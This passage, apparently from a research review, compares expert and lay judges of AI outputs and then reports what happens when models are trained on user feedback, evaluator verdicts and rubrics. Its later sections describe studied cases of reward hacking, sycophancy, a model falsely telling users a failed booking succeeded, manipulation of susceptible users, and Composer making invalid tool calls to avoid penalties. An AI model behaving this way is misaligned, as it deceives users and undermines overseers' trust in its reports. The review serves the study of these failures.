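One remedy is to ask reviewers an open question, such as whether anything is wrong, before they see the rubric. GDPval's written justifications serve a similar purpose, because graders can mention any fault they notice. If reviewers keep reporting the same fault, the project can add it to the guidelines.

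### Time, fatigue and cost

Confirming that something is missing often takes longer than checking something that is there. The clinician in *One note in three* took a median of two minutes per suspected fault, but the times ranged from 24 seconds to 13.9 minutes. The slowest check was for a missing diagnosis, because the clinician had to consult the whole transcript. In six hours, a reviewer could check 180 items at the median speed, about 26 at the slowest, and three at GDPval's average of 109 minutes.

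Reviewers may miss more errors as they tire. If two reviewers go through the same list in the same order, both will be tired by the end and more likely to miss the same errors there, which would undermine double rating. The voice-assistant study avoided this by giving each rater the sessions in a different random order.

Experts can cover more evaluations in the same time by writing rubrics that other people or models apply. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months producing 3,108 accepted rubrics, at an average of 17.7 minutes and about $29.50 each. A language model wrote rubrics for about $0.02 each, and the researchers report that using these did not reduce agreement on how to rank AI outputs in later experiments. But two rubrics can produce the same ranking even if one omits a rare, dangerous fault. Rubrics this specific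 are also hard to reuse, and the 919 hours covered only 823 patient encounters.

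## Trained and untrained judges compared on the same outputs

Experts are worth these prices only if they notice faults that cheaper judges miss. The most direct test is to show both groups the same outputs. Researchers have done this for fiction, emotional support, translation and medical advice, and for telling AI-written text from human writing. In most of these studies, the groups differed in more than their training.

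### Fiction

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes compete with three chatbots. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors. The writers then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which, and never judged their own work. A group of 516 college-educated general readers did the same judging task.

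At first the chatbots worked only from instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors and repeated the comparison.

| AI passages and question | Trained writers who chose the AI passage | General readers who chose the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI: closer to the author's style? | 29% (odds ratio 0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Prompted AI: better written? | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
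| Fine-tuned AI: closer to the author's style? | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |
| Fine-tuned AI: better written? | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |

The paper mainly reports odds ratios, where a figure below 1 favours the human passage. They make the preferences look stronger than they were. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, and since every choice for one is a choice against the other, each preference counts twice. An odds ratio of 0.16 therefore means that the writers chose the AI passage about 29% of the time, and not one time in seven. (The percentages for prompted AI are conversions from the odds ratios.)

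The writers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. With prompted AI, the writers' kappa was 0.58 for style and 0.41 for quality, compared with 0.10 and 0.08 for the general readers. At a kappa of 0.08, two general readers would pick the same passage about 55% of the time. The general readers did prefer the AI passages overall, but only slightly, and their individual tastes differed widely.

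Before they changed their minds, the writers may have been reacting partly to the features detected by Pangram, a program that identifies AI writing. Pangram recognised 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the writers tended to reject the passages that Pangram rated most likely to be AI-written, while general readers were much less sensitive to whatever it was detecting. Measurable features of style, particularly the density of clichés, explained about 16% of this effect among the writers before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards.

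So the writers probably relied in part on the same habits of style that give AI text away. This could be good judgement, since clichés are a fault whoever writes them. But the writers might also have guessed that a passage came from a chatbot and marked it down for that reason. Fine-tuning removed both the clichés and the clue they gave, so the reversal fits either explanation. The writers' agreement about quality then rose to 0.67, which suggests that they still shared a standard rather than guessing, and that the AI passages now met it more often.

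In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) looked at the reasons the 28 writers and 131 lay judges gave for their choices. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. The writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and particular images or sentences. The writers' initial preference for human passages is higher in this paper, at 82.7% of cases, and their later preference for AI passages is 62%, but the pattern is the same. After learning which passages they had chosen, many writers said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

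Both groups answered the same questions, so a difference in instructions is unlikely to explain the gap. The writers knew more about literature and had practised criticism for years, and the study doesn't show which mattered. They had also written all the human passages, and people from similar programmes may share a taste for one another's work.

Alternatively, the groups may have seen much the same things but valued them differently. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) modelled the preferences of 101 readers from five earlier studies, using 17 measurable features of the stories. The readers fell into two clusters. One, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes and the emotional course of the story. However, each study used readers of a single background,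 so the experts and lay readers judged different stories on different scales. This could account for some of the difference between the clusters.

### Emotional support

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared experts with crowdworkers on 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. The conversations came from four datasets, each with its own questions, such as how much the helper dismissed the person's feelings. The three experts, who are among the paper's authors, used the same questions and scales as the crowdworkers.

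The median kappa across the 21 questions was 0.58 between two experts and 0.33 between experts and crowdworkers, although the paper's discussion gives the second figure as 0.20. The crowdworkers also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the questions.

Experts and crowdworkers disagreed most strikingly about responses that the experts found dismissive. In 48% of those conversations, at least one crowdworker thought the response validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. For example, one helper wrote that "we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody has. Only one of four crowdworkers agreed, while the others thought it validated the person, showed understanding or encouraged them to say more.

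The 48% is higher than an individual crowdworker's error rate, because a typical conversation had three crowdworkers. If each had a 20% chance of misreading a dismissive response, at least one would do so 49% of the time. Kumar and colleagues add that the experts never split in this way. But a response counted as dismissive only if at least two of the three experts said so, so at most one could have missed it.

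In one of the datasets, the crowdworkers had received up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice annotations. Kumar and colleagues conclude that this didn't close the gap with the experts. The gap did remain on the question of whether the helper explored the person's feelings, where the workers' kappa with the experts was 0.51 and the experts' kappas with one another were 0.74 to 0.84. But on the other two questions, about warmth and about conveying understanding, the workers agreed with the experts' median rating at least as well as a typical pair of experts agreed with each other. The median of three experts is an easier target than one expert's rating because it smooths out individual quirks. Still, crowdworkers in the other datasets usually did worse against the same kind of target, so the training may have helped more than the paper suggests.

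### Translation

Machine translation researchers ran into this problem before chatbots became popular. WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, used crowdworkers to score its Chinese-to-English entries in 2020. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark every error in the same systems' output, with its type and severity. The two rankings were negatively correlated. The crowdworkers ranked a human translation last of nine, while the professionals ranked both human translations they assessed above every machine translation.

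The professionals had a better method as well as more skill. They could see the Chinese original, while WMT's crowdworkers compared each entry with an English reference translation. Freitag and colleagues therefore also had both groups score the translations from 0 to 6 with the Chinese original visible. The crowdworkers' averages ranged only from 4.83 to 5.11, and a machine translation system scored highest. The professionals again ranked the human translations first. This comparison is fairer but still unequal, because three professionals rated each segment and only one crowdworker did.

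In the English-to-German results, crowdworkers seem to have missed the quality of a less literal translation. One of the human translations was a deliberately free paraphrase by linguists. Professionals ranked it above every machine translation, but crowdworkers using the same scale ranked it fifth of ten. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers favour literal translations because those are easier to check.

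Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, came closer to isolating the effect of professional skill. They recruited 35 professional translators and 82 assessors, who were native Russian speakers with advanced English but needed no translation background. Both groups had the same training materials and calibration session, then marked errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations. The table also includes annotations from the WMT competition, whose annotators followed a simpler procedure.

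| Annotators | Errors found | Serious errors found | Flags that were right | Better translation identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, two translations side by side | 46.8% | 65.3% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Assessors, two translations side by side | 39.3% | 55.7% | 47.1% | 68.0% |
| Assessors, one translation at a time | 31.8% | 49.8% | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| WMT annotators | 12.3% | 26.6% | 61.9% | 42.7% |

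The professionals found more errors than the assessors did, but the errors that assessors flagged were just as likely to be real. Showing assessors two translations of the same text halved the gap in errors found, from 15 percentage points to 7.5, without extra training. A project that can't afford professionals could therefore gain a good deal by changing the layout of the task.

Time could explain much of the remaining difference. The professionals spent a median of 14 minutes per segment and the assessors 5, while WMT annotators spent little more than a minute. Popov and colleagues didn't test whether the assessors would match the professionals if given 14 minutes. The professionals had also passed a selection test that the assessors didn't take.

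One pass over 10,000 segments would cost about $48,900 with professionals and $6,500 with assessors. If two assessors missed serious errors independently, together they would find about 80% of those errors, more than a single professional would, for around a quarter of the price. They would also raise more false alarms.

These percentages measure agreement with other professionals. Popov and colleagues treated two professionals' annotations as correct and scored everyone else against each of them. Even a third professional found fewer than half of the errors that a colleague had marked. By the same measure, a system combining three language models found 82% of the serious errors, for about $1,700 per 10,000 segments.

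### Medical advice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether lay readers can recognise inaccurate medical answers in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They took 150 questions from a telemedicine website, had the early language model GPT-3 answer them, and asked four physicians whether each answer was accurate. Online participants then read a selection of GPT-3's answers and answers by doctors on the website, without knowing who had written them. Participants called 87% of the inaccurate AI answers valid, compared with 95% of the accurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. Their average trust in the inaccurate AI answers was 4.06 out of 5, slightly above the 3.85 for the doctors' answers.

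However, the "inaccurate" category included answers that three physicians rated "maybe" accurate and the fourth rated accurate, so participants who trusted an "inaccurate" answer weren't necessarily wrong. The physicians also knew that the answers came from an AI. Six other physicians, who rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy, but three of the original physicians, who did know, rated the AI's answers significantly lower. Despite their medical knowledge, they evidently judged answers partly by their origin.

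Lay readers catch some errors. *But it sounded confident*, a study of how accuracy, tone and disclaimers affect medical decisions, found that participants were very sceptical of inaccurate advice in some scenarios but often agreed with it in others. This would be expected if people know some medical facts and not others.

Newer models make fewer obvious errors. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings, but they still rated the three models differently, scoring GPT-5 highest on accuracy, completeness and urgency. The laypeople rated all three about equally well.

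But the groups had different instructions. Physicians rated accuracy and potential harm, among other things, while laypeople rated how understandable, trustworthy and easy to act on the answers were. If three models differed in accuracy but were equally easy to understand, both groups would be right.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* avoids this difficulty by having beginner, advanced and expert evaluators answer the same questions about 70 pairs of answers on medicines, one by a physician and one by a chatbot. All three preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time. They agreed much less about factual errors, which the beginner found in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. On a scale similar to kappa, their agreement was 0.94 for the preferences and 0.49 for the errors.

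A beginner would therefore have been good enough to choose between the physicians and the chatbot, but not to list the chatbot's mistakes. Choosing was easy because the physicians' answers were much better. It would be harder with two good chatbots, where the choice might depend on a single wrong dose.

### Recognising AI-written text

For many of these tasks, a judge's answers can only be checked against another expert's opinion. When the task is telling AI-written text from human writing, researchers can check the answers against who actually wrote each text. People without formal training have also done best on this task.

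Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave nine freelancers 60 articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half by GPT-4o on the same topics. Four of the freelancers, who never used chatbots or never used them for writing, flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI-written but also about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The other five, who often used chatbots to write or edit, flagged 93% of the AI articles and only about 4% of the human ones. Neither group was trained for the task or told which answers were right.

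The five frequent users then judged 240 more articles, including some by newer models and some that the researchers had reworded to disguise them. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong only once. Russell and colleagues had first noticed one person who did exceptionally well, then looked for four more with similar experience. All four also did well, so luck is an unlikely explanation. With so few people, though, the advantage might come partly from something else they shared, such as being careful readers.

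Using a chatbot may informally train people to recognize AI writing, because they read a lot of text that they know came from an AI. The frequent users had learned which words and tidy conclusions AI models overuse. The other four treated any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They were wrong about half the time, yet rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5, not far below the frequent users' 4.39.

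Skill learned from experience can also become outdated. One frequent user, who relied heavily on informal language as a sign of human authorship, caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds. The same person caught only 17% of the articles by a newer model, o1-pro, and none when the researchers had instructed o1-pro to sound more human. The group's majority vote still caught nearly all of the o1-pro articles, because most of the other members relied on different clues.

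Most people seem unable to tell AI text from human text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants rated news texts written by people and by six language models, and their ratings of the human and AI texts did not differ significantly. Each participant gave only about two ratings, too few to identify individuals who were good at telling them apart. A developer looking for such people would do better to test candidates on texts of known origin than to choose them by their qualifications.

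### Whose verdict should be the standard

When experts supply the answer key, lay judges get no credit for catching the experts' mistakes. In the translation study, an error that an assessor noticed but the professionals overlooked would have counted as a false alarm. Studies of this kind therefore build in some of the experts' advantage, and how much depends on how often the experts are wrong.

This worry is minor when someone can check the facts. A physician who says that twelve paracetamol tablets a day is too many can point to the limit on the packet, and a translator can point to the sentence that the translation got wrong. Their verdicts deserve priority because other people can examine the evidence for them. If the evidence contradicts the expert, the evidence should take priority.

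Asking for that evidence also helps when experts disagree. In *COACH meets QUORUM* (2026), six experts rated AI-generated health counselling for correctness, and their individual averages ranged from 2.75 to 4.88 out of 5. The researchers attribute this range mainly to some experts being stricter than others. Averaging the scores would hide whether the strictest expert had found a real mistake or just disliked vague advice.

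Fiction has no source document against which to check the judges' choices. A supporter of the trained writers could argue that they agree with one another, give specific reasons and notice weaknesses that become tiresome with repetition. A general reader who sees only one passage may enjoy a phrase that the model uses in every story. A supporter of general readers could reply that most books are written for them, and that the trained writers may agree because their programmes taught them to admire the same things. If a company wants stories that the public will enjoy, the public's choices are direct evidence, while trained writers can at best predict what the public will like.

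However, the general readers agreed so little with one another that it is hard to say which stories the public prefers. A model that always produced the majority's favourite would disappoint many of them. Marco and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat such differences as information about readers, not as noise around a single true score. A developer who followed this advice would record who preferred which story and perhaps offer different styles.

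Emotional support falls between these cases, and the right standard depends on the question. A careful reader can tell from the text whether the helper gave unsolicited advice, but the person seeking support knows best whether the response made them feel understood. One of the datasets that Kumar and colleagues used included ratings by the people who had asked for support. On six questions about how the response would make the person feel, crowdworkers' predictions agreed with those ratings more closely than experts' did (median kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.11).

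Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowdworkers and the people seeking support may have been generous in the same way. Politeness could inflate both sets of ratings. Even so, the experts were poor at predicting what the people seeking support would report, so expert scores are a weak substitute for asking them. The experts may be better at judging whether the support did any good, which the person receiving it can't always tell at the time.

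### What users judge better

Users have information that outside evaluators lack. They know what they meant by a vague request. Someone who asks for a "short" summary may want two sentences or two pages, and a trained reviewer who sees only the request has to guess. Users also know their own circumstances. A physician might approve a dosing table that tells a man with a headache to take tablets at 3 a.m., but the man knows whether he would get up to take them.

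Laypeople are the best source on whether they understood an answer. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. Shekar and colleagues found that participants understood AI answers better than doctors' answers, whether or not the AI was accurate. A physician can confirm that an answer mentions giant cell arteritis, but because she already knows the term, she may easily miss that the patient doesn't realise he needs to go to hospital today.

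Patients and clinicians also look for different things when they read the same kind of answer. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of earlier studies, found that patients often appreciated the extra detail in AI answers, while clinicians in several studies checked whether the content was correct and safe. Longer answers can help people understand, according to the review, and users can say whether the extra detail helped them.

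But an answer can completely satisfy a user whose request is based on a mistake, as the man's question about his supposed migraine was.

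## What happens when AI systems are trained on each signal

A developer who counts the man's satisfaction with the model's wrong answer will get a slightly inaccurate total, but training on it will make the model write more answers like that one.

### Why a good measure can be a bad target

Training on a signal changes the answers that the signal is used to judge. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's answers are correct, and users approve of 80% of those. Another 20% contain errors that users notice, and users approve of 20% of those. The remaining 10% flatter the user and contain an error that users don't notice, and users approve of 90% of those. Approval is a fairly good measure of how accurate this chatbot's answers are, because 81% of approved answers are correct, compared with 45% of disapproved ones.

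Now the developer trains the chatbot on approval, with the usual penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. In theory, the best possible result multiplies the original share of each kind of answer by exp(k × approval), then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. A larger k means a weaker penalty and so more pressure to win approval.

| Training pressure | Correct | Noticeable error | Flattery with a hidden error | Approval |
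|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 70% | 20% | 10% | 69% |
| Light (k = 5) | 80% | 1% | 19% | 81% |
| Heavy (k = 20) | 49% | 0% | 51% | 85% |
| Very heavy (k = 50) | 5% | 0% | 95% | 90% |

Light training makes the chatbot more accurate, mainly by removing the errors that users notice. Heavier training replaces correct answers with flattering ones. Approval rises throughout, so a developer who watches only approval can't tell when accuracy starts to fall.

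Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this mechanism mathematically. Roughly, if answers that endorse the user's stated belief earn more reward on average than answers that don't, training makes endorsement more common. In their computational experiments, such reward gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent the increase. Such a penalty wouldn't help with errors unrelated to agreement, such as a wrong dose that the user had no opinion about.

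### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and more use of feedback from users. One change added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour more agreeable answers, so their clicks probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

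The new model did more than flatter people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The A/B test was favourable and the automated tests generally looked good, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and its research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, weren't yet part of the release process. Hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

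OpenAI launched the update anyway, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing the next day. The company monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

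In its 2 May account, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even subtle updates.

The case is good evidence that trained testers can sense a fault that clicks don't reveal. But "slightly off" is hard to act on. If a tester had reported that the model agreed with people who were wrong, OpenAI could have checked this before the launch by giving the model a set of false claims. OpenAI also doesn't say how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, so one correct hunch doesn't show how reliable their hunches are.

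The case also does not prove that the thumbs ratings caused the problem, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison with the same update minus the new reward. Users seem to have helped expose the fault within days of the full launch, so their feedback was more useful then than the A/B test had been beforehand.

### Simulated users who reward manipulation

Five months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had reported a more extreme version of this failure, produced in a controlled setting. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then trained it to give more replies like those rated highly and fewer like those rated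 poorly, and repeated the process over several rounds.

In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs, steal or do something else harmful, and rated it well when it supported them, so the model learned to encourage them. In another, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed in a way the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. It also learned to leave out the risks when people asked whether to try something harmful, and to agree with extreme political opinions.

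Most real users wouldn't reward such behaviour, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users susceptible. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and behaved appropriately with the rest. It could identify them from background information that implied, for example, that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result held even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. Someone who checked 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users.

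Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. When GPT-4o-mini removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying about its success but began talking people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to change the therapy model's behaviour but improved its scores on standard safety tests. Those tests often failed to distinguish the manipulative models from the original.

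Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when a model can't see which users want validation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to offer emotional support to simulated users, with the user's final emotional state as the reward. They varied, from 0% to 50%, the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then showed the trained models 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, half by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be at fault.

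Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters, meaning it told them they weren't in the wrong and mentioned no fault of theirs. Training without validation-seekers left this figure at 34–36%. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points. Asking for honesty hardly helped. Across the runs with many validation-seekers, endorsement rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who didn't ask.

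The model still distinguished posters who were at fault from those who were not, but it became more lenient with both groups. In the terms used earlier for fake faces, C fell but d′ did not. When users stated their goals during training, the model behaved more like the one Williams and colleagues trained. It endorsed at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed others less often than before training.

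This suggests developers should look at whose reactions they train on, because a minority's reactions can lower the standard for everyone. Zhang and colleagues also tried penalising endorsement, but the effects varied between training runs. Standard tests for sycophancy and empathy again did not detect the change.

Experiments with simulated users may give a poor estimate of the size of these effects. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were highly sycophantic from their first reply, while real users became only slightly more sycophantic over a conversation. Real users and models reinforced each other's sycophancy, but models became less sycophantic when simulated users became more so. Experiments with simulated users could therefore overstate the initial pressure on a model and miss the mutual reinforcement that develops with real ones.

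### Training on hearts and accepted suggestions

Meta has tested similar training on real users. They can add a heart to a message from its chatbot, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would receive a heart.

This reward model's scores closely tracked the actual changes in the rate of hearts, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot that the researchers had not trained to earn hearts. The researchers then used it to train versions of Llama 3 70B, alongside a safety reward and a helpfulness reward based on expert annotators' comparisons. These versions differed only in the weight of the hearts reward.

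| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data, since people often add one at the end of a pleasant conversation. People were probably reacting to the whole conversation, but the reward model attributed the hearts to the farewell, so the model learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one that weighted hearts more heavily repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish.

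The 28% increase amounts to roughly 280 extra hearts per million messages, and it came mostly from role-play, relationship support and companionship. Meta can learn very little from it about the hundreds of thousands of messages that received no heart. Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one. The direction is clear, but the percentages mean little because only differences between a reward model's scores matter. They also found that the hearts model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, which means it could give a high score to a warm message confirming the man's twelve tablets a day. They concluded that the model was probably useful only for tone and style.

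Accepting a suggested piece of code is more closely tied to a person's work than adding a heart. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In the paper's simplified example, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

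The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with a fifth fewer interruptions. This is a benefit, and programmers are well placed to judge when suggestions are distracting. But a suggestion with a subtle bug receives the full reward of 0.75 if the programmer accepts it, and the account includes no information on whether the accepted code was any better.

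Cursor's Composer, which carries out longer coding tasks, found ways to game its reward. It often has to call tools, for instance to read a file, and the training software originally discarded examples with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward again after noticing that Composer's rate of editing was falling sharply.

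Jackson and colleagues, who trained Composer, argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each exploit works like a bug report. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code. The argument is persuasive for broken tool calls and missing edits, because programmers notice when they don't get the code they asked for. It is weaker for hidden security flaws, because a flawed edit can stay in the code for months without a complaint, and the reward will count it as a success.

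### Evaluators with a time limit

More careful evaluators can also be misled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to check a model's answer about a long story, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check a program. They practised first and earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers compared their verdicts on models before and after RLHF.

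For the story questions, one reward model was trained on other evaluators' verdicts about similar answers, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. Programs earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests, because the students mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
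| Story questions, evaluators' verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' work became little or no more accurate. On the story questions, they learned to support wrong answers with invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The evaluators worked at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the stories and spending slightly longer on the programs. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

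Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training setup inflated these results. The software cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could judge an argument only by how convincing it sounded.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Arena votes, using full stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result may also have depended on the older model or other details. They reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human evaluation. About a third of the programming problems had also been cut short, though they would be somewhat surprised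 if this explained most of the effect there.

In their reply, published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that many companies cut long texts during training, and that real overseers don't have time to check long articles either. This reasonably describes some oversight. A reward model that can't see the story is much like the man with the headache, who can't check the dose without the packet. But Wen and colleagues had presented their setup as standard practice, and the failed replication is good evidence that giving the model and its judge the relevant facts can change the outcome.

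Carroll also co-led the experiments with simulated users, and he and his co-authors accept that training on user feedback has already misled people in real products. They dispute only how much the same thing happens in ordinary training on paid annotators' judgements.

### How models exploit rubrics

Many developers now train models on rubrics, which seem less vulnerable to flattery. Typically, an LLM judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Suppose the rubric for the headache question gives 5 points for stating the maximum daily dose, 5 for advising urgent care and 2 for including a table. An answer that does all three earns the full 12 points, even if it adds that the jaw pain probably comes from grinding his teeth, because no criterion deducts points for false reassurance.

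Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far models exploit a judge's mistakes. They trained a small model on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had three much stronger models check the judge's decisions. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria the judge had newly started to count as met. In medicine, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% by the end. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the checkers rejected 15–21%, with no upward trend.

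Weak and strong judges made similar mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, only implied the required point, or covered the right topic without making the specific claim. For example, a judge might decide that "see a doctor" meets a criterion that requires the answer to send a man to hospital today and warn him about blindness.

Better judging solved only part of the problem. On medical questions, strong judges preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's for 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's for 78.4% when they didn't. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

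Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were lopsided. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. As training went on, answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. An automated system generated the training rubrics, so better-written ones may reduce this problem. But physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a medical test, and about 76% of their weight also rewards including something.

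In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, grade the model's answers to separate test questions. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, much as accuracy does in the invented chatbot example, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

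Their remedy is to leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing extra whenever that criterion is missing. This works less well when some criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria are almost the same and each is missing half the time, all three are missing only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also tested dropping similar criteria as a group.

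Leaving out about half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, so the method slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Developers can also stop training earlier, but they can't tell when to stop from the judge's own score. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that takes less compute than a panel of strong judges. They measure how likely the model is, without seeing the rubric, to write the answers it would give when shown the rubric. In their experiments, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

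Researchers can study such exploits more precisely if they know the judge's weaknesses in advance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed with particular biases planted in the judge, and an automated system for detecting when a model exploits them.

### Does trained judgement resist better?

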